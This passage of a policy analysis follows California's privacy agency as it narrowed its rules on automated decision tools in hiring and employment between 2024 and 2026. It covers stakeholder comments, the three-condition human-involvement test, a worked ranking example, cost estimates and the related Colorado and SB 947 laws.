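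The letter went further than Scherer on the quality of human review. Under the draft, a company could refuse an opt-out if it let people appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. The coalition wanted to protect those reviewers from punishment, which would have helped the doctor in the Cigna example. For hiring, firing, disciplinary and pay decisions, it wanted appeals answered within 14 days, instead of the draft's 45 to 90. It also wanted companies relying on the appeal exception for those decisions to evaluate the worker themselves before acting on the software's output. The coalition cited research showing that people tend to accept an automated result even when other evidence suggests it is wrong.

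Neither Scherer nor CDT asked for a more modest remedy, such as requiring a company that claimed its tool was exempt to record its reasons and keep them for the agency. An investigator could then have tested those reasons, though the requirement would not have informed applicants.

Much of CDT's comment dealt with what would happen once the rules applied. CDT praised several parts of the draft and asked for changes to others.

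| Subject | CDT's view of the draft | What CDT wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Improved, because it now included predictions of intelligence, ability and aptitude | No further change |
| Risk assessments: the balance | Too easy to offset a person's privacy risks with benefits to the business | Count benefits to others only in certain cases, and only if they significantly outweigh the risks |
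| Risk assessments: human review | Listed only as a safeguard to consider | Evaluate whether reviewers have the training, information and authority to override the tool |
| Vendors' disclosures | "All facts necessary" was too vague | Vendors give customers their own risk assessments |
| Agency powers | No clear steps after an inadequate risk assessment | Power to demand evidence, hold a hearing, and restrict or ban the use |
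| Notices before use | Too little to help people decide whether to opt out | State the risks and any alternative to the tool |
| Requests for access and appeals | Rightly subject to the same deadlines as other privacy requests | Also let an authorized agent, as well as the worker, request access |
| Notices after adverse decisions | Left out discipline and changes to schedules or assignments | Add these, and explain the reasoning behind each decision |

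The requests on access and scheduling mattered most for people who already had a job. A warehouse worker whose shifts changed every week might not want to question the employer alone, and a union could make the request as the worker's agent. But each of these improvements depended on the definition, because a company that had exempted its software would owe the worker no notice after a schedule change, however detailed the notice rules were.

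### The business objections

Most of the business speakers on 8 November thought the draft covered too much. They usually cited the agency's estimate that the regulations would cost California businesses about $3.5 billion. Lucy Chinkezian of the Civil Justice Association of California, which represents business interests, thought even that figure was probably too low. Others cited the agency's projection that the state would lose 98,000 jobs, and noted that two-thirds of the affected businesses were small.

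The cost estimate covered the whole package, including cybersecurity audits and updates to existing privacy rules, so it doesn't show what notices about hiring software would cost or how much a broader definition would add. The labor coalition thought such notices would be cheap because an employer could include them in the job application. That is plausible for a short notice alone, but less convincing when a small company must also assess the risks of every tool it buys.

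Several complaints concerned duties other than the basic disclosure Scherer was defending. Kyle Shannon, who runs a small video company, supported a right to opt out but said that firms like his could not maintain a second, manual system for the few people who opted out. Lartease Tiffith of the Interactive Advertising Bureau feared that explaining a tool's logic would expose trade secrets. These are reasonable objections to a broad opt-out or a detailed explanation, but they don't justify keeping an applicant from learning that software scored her, since telling her that reveals no formula and requires no second system.

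Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, came closer to disputing Scherer's point. He objected that the rules could create opt-out rights "where AI is not actually making decisions". A notice and an opt-out may not be worth the trouble if a manager barely glances at a score, but only the company knows whether that is so, and Singleton did not say how anyone else would find out.

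The objection about legal authority was a greater threat to Scherer's proposal, because it could succeed even if he was right about how companies would behave. CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, argued that the draft exceeded the agency's powers and intruded on work that belonged to the legislature and the governor. TechFreedom, a think tank, complained that the definition covered "virtually any software" and turned a privacy law into an AI law. The most specific argument, in a written comment that the CPPA published, was that the phrase "automated decisionmaking" came from European privacy law, where it refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. On that reading, the agency had no authority to regulate tools that advise a human, and restoring "facilitate" would have made the rule more vulnerable in court.

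The California statute gives some reason to doubt this reading. The passage Shetty quoted in 2022 requires the agency to regulate the use of automated decision-making technology, "including profiling", and does not contain the word "solely". Profiling means analyzing or predicting something about a person, which software can do without making a decision. Gedye told the board that the rules were well within the agency's authority. Still, the argument gave a cautious agency a reason to keep some test of human involvement.

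The complaint about scope was partly compatible with Scherer's. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF 2025) asked the agency to amend "substantially facilitate" because businesses needed more certainty about which systems it covered. Even an honest employer would have had trouble applying the phrase, which a dishonest one could have exploited. Travis Frazier of the Association of National Advertisers suggested that, if the agency kept a broad definition, it should limit the rules to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects". That limit would have excluded most of the advertising and product recommendations that worried the business speakers. It could also have kept the résumé software within the rules, as long as coverage did not depend on how much weight the manager gave the score.

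## The narrowed privacy rules, May 2025 to December 2026

On 9 May 2025 the privacy agency published a redraft that narrowed the rules, contrary to what Scherer and CDT wanted. Scherer had asked for rules that cover any tool that helps a person decide. The redraft covered a tool only if it replaced the person's judgment, or if nobody was sufficiently involved in the decision. The board received hundreds of comments on this version, according to the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The agency made no further substantive changes, and the board adopted the text unanimously on 24 July.

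### Why the agency narrowed the definition

Business groups had asked for something very close to the redraft. In February, CalChamber proposed limiting opt-outs to "significant decisions made without human involvement". On the day CDT filed its comment, members of the California Legislature sent the agency their own concerns in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), noting that the legislature had considered many AI bills in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency to avoid stifling industry. According to the National Law Review, the final rules reflected such concerns. *Lessons Learned from California's Privacy Rulemaking*, published by CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project, credits the agency with adopting many suggestions from CCIA and others.

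In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the CPPA confirmed that it had narrowed the definition in response to comments recommending that change. It wanted to begin with a higher-risk use of the technology, which it described as use "without any human involvement". It also said that a narrower definition would be simpler for businesses to apply and closer to the law in other places, and that it might revisit the definition later.

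None of these reasons addresses Scherer's objection that outsiders cannot tell whether a company's reviewers really decide anything. The CPPA's appeal to other laws was also selective. The agency said in its notice of the redraft that it had added the Civil Rights Council's final text to its rulemaking file. It followed that text in excluding ordinary software such as spreadsheets but, unlike the Council, did not cover tools that merely facilitate a decision.

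### What counts as human involvement

CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define ADMT as technology that applies computation to personal information in order to "replace human decisionmaking" or to "substantially replace" it. A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. For a person's part to count as involvement, that person must meet three conditions:

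1. They know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision.
2. They review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A hiring manager who reads everything but doesn't know that the software's score only measures similarity to current staff probably fails the first condition. A manager who signs the software's list of 80 names without reading it fails the second, even if company policy gives the manager the final say. An assistant who reads every résumé but cannot overrule the software fails the third.

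The duties apply when a business uses ADMT for a significant decision. For workers, that means decisions on hiring, promotion, pay, demotion, suspension and termination, and on assigning work to employees. The redraft left out assigning work to independent contractors, but decisions about their pay still count.

The final text also ruled out the argument that scoring software is ADMT simply because it profiles people. Profiling counts only if it replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. The CPPA listed this addition among its "non-substantial changes", which suggests the agency had never interpreted the 2024 draft's sentence on profiling as a separate way for a tool to qualify.

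### One ranking tool under five definitions

Suppose software ranks 500 applicants for a job. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications and chooses some of those applicants to interview. Nobody opens the other 480. The company is large enough for the CCPA to apply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, puts the revenue threshold at about $28 million a year, with alternative thresholds for companies that handle or sell a lot of personal data.

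| Definition | Does it cover the ranking of the 480? | Does it cover the ranking of the 20? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 draft: "facilitate human decisionmaking" | Yes. The recruiter used the ranking to decide whom to read | Yes, for the same reason |
| November 2024 draft: replaces the decision, or is a "key factor" in it | Yes. The ranking replaced the recruiter's judgment | Only if the ranking was a key factor in choosing among the 20 |
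| State Administrative Manual: "assist or replace", with a material impact | Yes. The 480 lost their chance of an interview | Probably, though the company could dispute the impact |
| Final privacy rule: no human involvement | Yes, on the better reading. Nobody analyzed their applications | No, if the recruiter meets all three conditions |
| Civil Rights Council: "facilitates" a decision on an employment benefit | Yes | Yes |

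The final privacy rule therefore treats applicants in the same round of hiring differently. The company might reply that a human took part in all 500 decisions, because the recruiter looked over the whole ranking and could have opened any application. The rule's wording weighs against this reply because it also requires the reviewer to analyze other relevant information. For the applicant in 300th place, the most relevant information is the application, which nobody read. But the definition doesn't mention a reviewer who checks only part of a list, so the company could still make its argument.

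If the rule applies to the 480, the company should in practice notify all 500. A business must give notice before or when it collects the information it plans to process, and it can't know then who will finish in the top 20. The notice must explain the tool's specific purpose, the kinds of information that affect the ranking and how the company uses the result. It must also tell applicants how to request access to information about the tool's use on them.

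Most of the 500 still could not opt out of the ranking. A company may refuse an opt-out from a hiring tool that it uses solely to assess people's ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. If the pool had 250 men and 250 women, and the top 20 were 14 men and 6 women, the selection rates would be 5.6 percent for men and 2.4 percent for women, a ratio of 0.43. If the company could not justify that result under FEHA, it would lose the opt-out exception too.

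The company could also take the tool outside the privacy rules by having the recruiter read the other 480 applications, which would take 16 hours at two minutes each. The definition sets no minimum time, so the company might be tempted to allow only 20 seconds for each.

### Whether the test closes the gap

The test does close the loophole that Scherer described most concretely. A company can no longer rely on an internal policy that gives people the final say, because authority is only one of the three conditions. The second condition is also easier to investigate than whether a score was a "key factor", since software logs may record whether the recruiter opened an application and for how long, but they can't record how much the score influenced the decision.

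Some critics made the test sound weaker than it is. In the coalition letter of 2 June 2025, published by EPIC, unions and civil society groups wrote that "even a modicum of human involvement" would put a tool out of scope. In a separate letter the same day, *Comments on Proposed Risk Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2025), the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, EPIC and others objected to an exemption for "even glancing involvement". Glancing involvement would not meet the second condition, although the agency encouraged this reading by describing its target as use without "any" human involvement.

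The more serious weakness is that a reviewer can meet every condition and still defer to the software. A trained recruiter with full authority might read each file carefully and follow the ranking 99 times out of 100. The November 2024 draft would have covered that tool because the ranking was plainly a key factor, but the final rule does not. The test does not account for the research on deference to software that the coalition had cited in January.

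The company also still decides first whether its recruiters are involved enough, as the coalition complained again in June, and if it decides they are, it owes applicants no notice. Scherer's Catch-22 therefore remains, but it now concerns the recruiters' involvement. An investigator can establish that more easily than the fact at issue before, but an applicant is no more likely to know there is anything to investigate.

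Lawyers for employers have noticed the incentive. An article in the National Law Review explained that organizations could keep using these tools and avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if they had enough human involvement. The employment law firm Littler offers advice on changing technologies or practices "to avoid triggering assessments", meaning the written risk assessments that the rules also require. This supports Scherer's prediction that companies would look for ways out. But a company that gives its recruiters the time and authority to disagree with the software is doing what the definition encourages, so this is not evidence of bad faith.

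The risk assessment requirement may cover some tools that fall outside the definition of ADMT. A business must assess certain automated processing based on the systematic observation of job applicants, employees or contractors, and the agency's description of that trigger does not mention ADMT. The agency can demand the resulting report within 30 days, but the ADMT access provisions give workers no comparable right to it, so this helps investigators more than workers.

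### What became of CDT's requests

CDT wanted risk assessments to examine whether human reviewers had the training, information and authority to override a tool. The agency deleted the risk-assessment provision on human involvement but included very similar criteria in its new definition of ADMT. The criteria now determine whether the rules cover a tool, whereas CDT had proposed them as a check on tools already covered. CDT also wanted reviewers to exercise their authority, but the final rule requires only that they have it.

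| CDT's request | Outcome in the final rules |
|---|---|
| Use the State Administrative Manual's definition | Rejected in favor of a narrower one |
| Keep predictions of intelligence, ability and aptitude in "profiling" | Kept, but profiling is ADMT only if it replaces human decisionmaking |
| Keep the definition of behavioral advertising | Overtaken: the agency removed the provisions that used it |
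| Count benefits to others only if they significantly outweigh privacy risks | Dropped, along with the draft's ban on processing whose risks outweigh its benefits |
| Make businesses explain whom they consulted, or why they consulted nobody | Not adopted; consulting outsiders is optional |
| Make vendors share their own risk assessments | Dropped: vendors owe only the facts available to them that a customer needs for its assessment |
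| Let the agency hold a hearing and restrict a tool after a poor risk assessment | Not added to the risk-assessment rules |
| State a tool's risks and alternatives in the notice before use | Partly met: the notice describes the alternative for people who opt out, but not the risks |
| Keep deadlines for access requests and appeals | Kept |
| Let a worker's agent request access | Not added to the access section, though a separate section deals with agents |
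| Extend notices after adverse decisions to discipline and scheduling | Overtaken: the agency deleted these notices |
| Explain the reasoning and supply statistics on outputs | Partly met: the business must explain the tool's logic on request, but statistics are optional |
| Bar employers from reusing data gathered by scanning staff emails | No such change |

Apart from the change to the definition, workers lost the most when the notice after an adverse decision was deleted. The coalition gave the example of a fast-food worker who loses a job because of an algorithm and never finds out. The CPPA answered that removing this notice would reduce the burden on businesses, and that people would still learn about the tool from the notice before its use. But an employer that regularly uses a tool to assign work can send one consolidated notice instead of a new one each time, so a worker may have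 read it months before an unexplained cut in hours. The coalition was right that an earlier notice is a poor substitute, although it exaggerated when it wrote that workers would have to "magically divine" that the employer had used ADMT.

The coalition was also right that the access provisions became weaker. Employers must explain, clearly enough for the worker to understand, how the tool processed the worker's information. They may include the output, such as the worker's score, but the rules do not expressly require it.

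CDT signed neither of the June letters, though it had signed the February 2024 letter with many of the same groups. Not signing does not mean that it accepted the redraft. Scherer is not known to have commented publicly on the redraft or the final rules, and his November 2024 testimony concerned a definition that the agency later abandoned.

### The remaining burden on business

Business groups did not get everything they wanted either. In a comment of 2 June 2025, the Entertainment Software Association welcomed "significant improvements" but asked for more changes to the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. After the rules became final, Argento, Gordon and Ray called them burdensome in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges* and told employers they were the most stringent in the United States.

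The CPPA's revised estimates weaken that complaint as it applies to the ADMT rules. The agency cut its forecast of direct costs over ten years from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Cybersecurity audits account for 71 percent of the lower figure and the ADMT rules for 9 percent, or about $448 million. The agency expected the ADMT rules to apply to 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses covered by the CCPA. If those firms bear the whole $448 million, they will pay an average of about $86,000 each over the decade.

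These figures don't show how much the narrower definition saved. Part of the reduction came from easier cybersecurity audits and from a corrected assumption about what businesses already do. The count of 5,233 firms is based on the agency's "knowledge and expertise". A firm that wrongly exempts itself will not bear the cost.

The coalition reasoned from the 10 percent figure that fewer than 10 percent of workers would have protection, since not every worker at a given firm is subject to ADMT. That doesn't follow, because firms differ in size. If the tenth of firms using ADMT are mostly large employers, they could employ half the workforce. Neither side had data on how many workers the rules would cover.

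The estimate of first-year job losses, which business speakers had cited against the proposal, fell only from 98,000 to 92,000. The same analysis projects that the whole package will create 358,000 jobs by the tenth year, mainly because the cybersecurity and risk-assessment rules are expected to prevent costly crimes. Neither estimate is a useful guide to the cost of telling applicants about hiring software.

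### Compliance dates and later laws

The Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on 22 September 2025, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, and the agency announced the approval the next day. They took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the ADMT requirements, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Risk-assessment duties began in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 April 2028 to send the agency their first attestations and summaries.

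The ADMT compliance date had not changed by 20 November 2026, when Zweifel-Keegan described the new year as the real start of compliance. No lawsuit against the ADMT rules is known. There is also no record yet of how companies apply the human-involvement test, because the duties that depend on it have not taken effect.

Colorado's new law on automated decisions takes effect on the same day and comes closer to what Scherer wanted. It covers tools that "make, guide or assist" a decision about a person, if the output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. In the example of the 500 applicants, it would probably cover the ranking of the 20 as well as the 480. Colorado also requires companies to explain adverse decisions, including the tool's role. A company there still has to judge whether a factor was trivial, but it has much less room to exempt itself. The California agency's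 wish to align with other jurisdictions therefore justifies its definition less well than it did in 2025.

California has since passed SB 947, a law on automated decisions to fire or discipline workers, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Dent (2026) reported its enactment on 1 October 2026 in *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and a human reviewer must independently verify the decision using information from outside the system.

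That duty is stronger than anything in the privacy rules, which let a company fully automate a dismissal if it gives the required notices and a way to opt out or appeal. But the two laws may work against each other. A reviewer who properly verifies a dismissal under SB 947 will often meet the privacy agency's three conditions, so the software would no longer count as ADMT and the worker would lose the privacy notice and access rights. SB 947 requires its own notice to employees only when the employer is "primarily relying" on an automated system. An employer will have to decide for itself whether it relied primarily on the software, a judgment very close to the one Scherer objected to in the 2024 draft.

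The privacy agency is also considering further rules on workers' data, though CPPA's *Employee data* describes it as still exploring whether changes are necessary. When the agency's board adopted the ADMT rules, board member Alastair Mactaggart said that "nothing is written in stone". Between 20 April and 20 May 2026 the agency took preliminary comments on how the CCPA should apply to applicants and workers during hiring, employment and departure. Industry groups asked it to hold off entirely, saying businesses were already struggling to keep up with the state's changing requirements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Tech Firms Oppose California Employee Data Privacy Rules* (2026).

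The agency has begun to examine companies that no one has complained about. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit* reported in July 2026 that the agency's first audit of a whole sector would examine how transportation, delivery and other gig platforms handle the personal information of consumers and workers. From January 2027, such an audit could also check whether the people who supposedly review a platform's automated decisions have the time and authority to change them.
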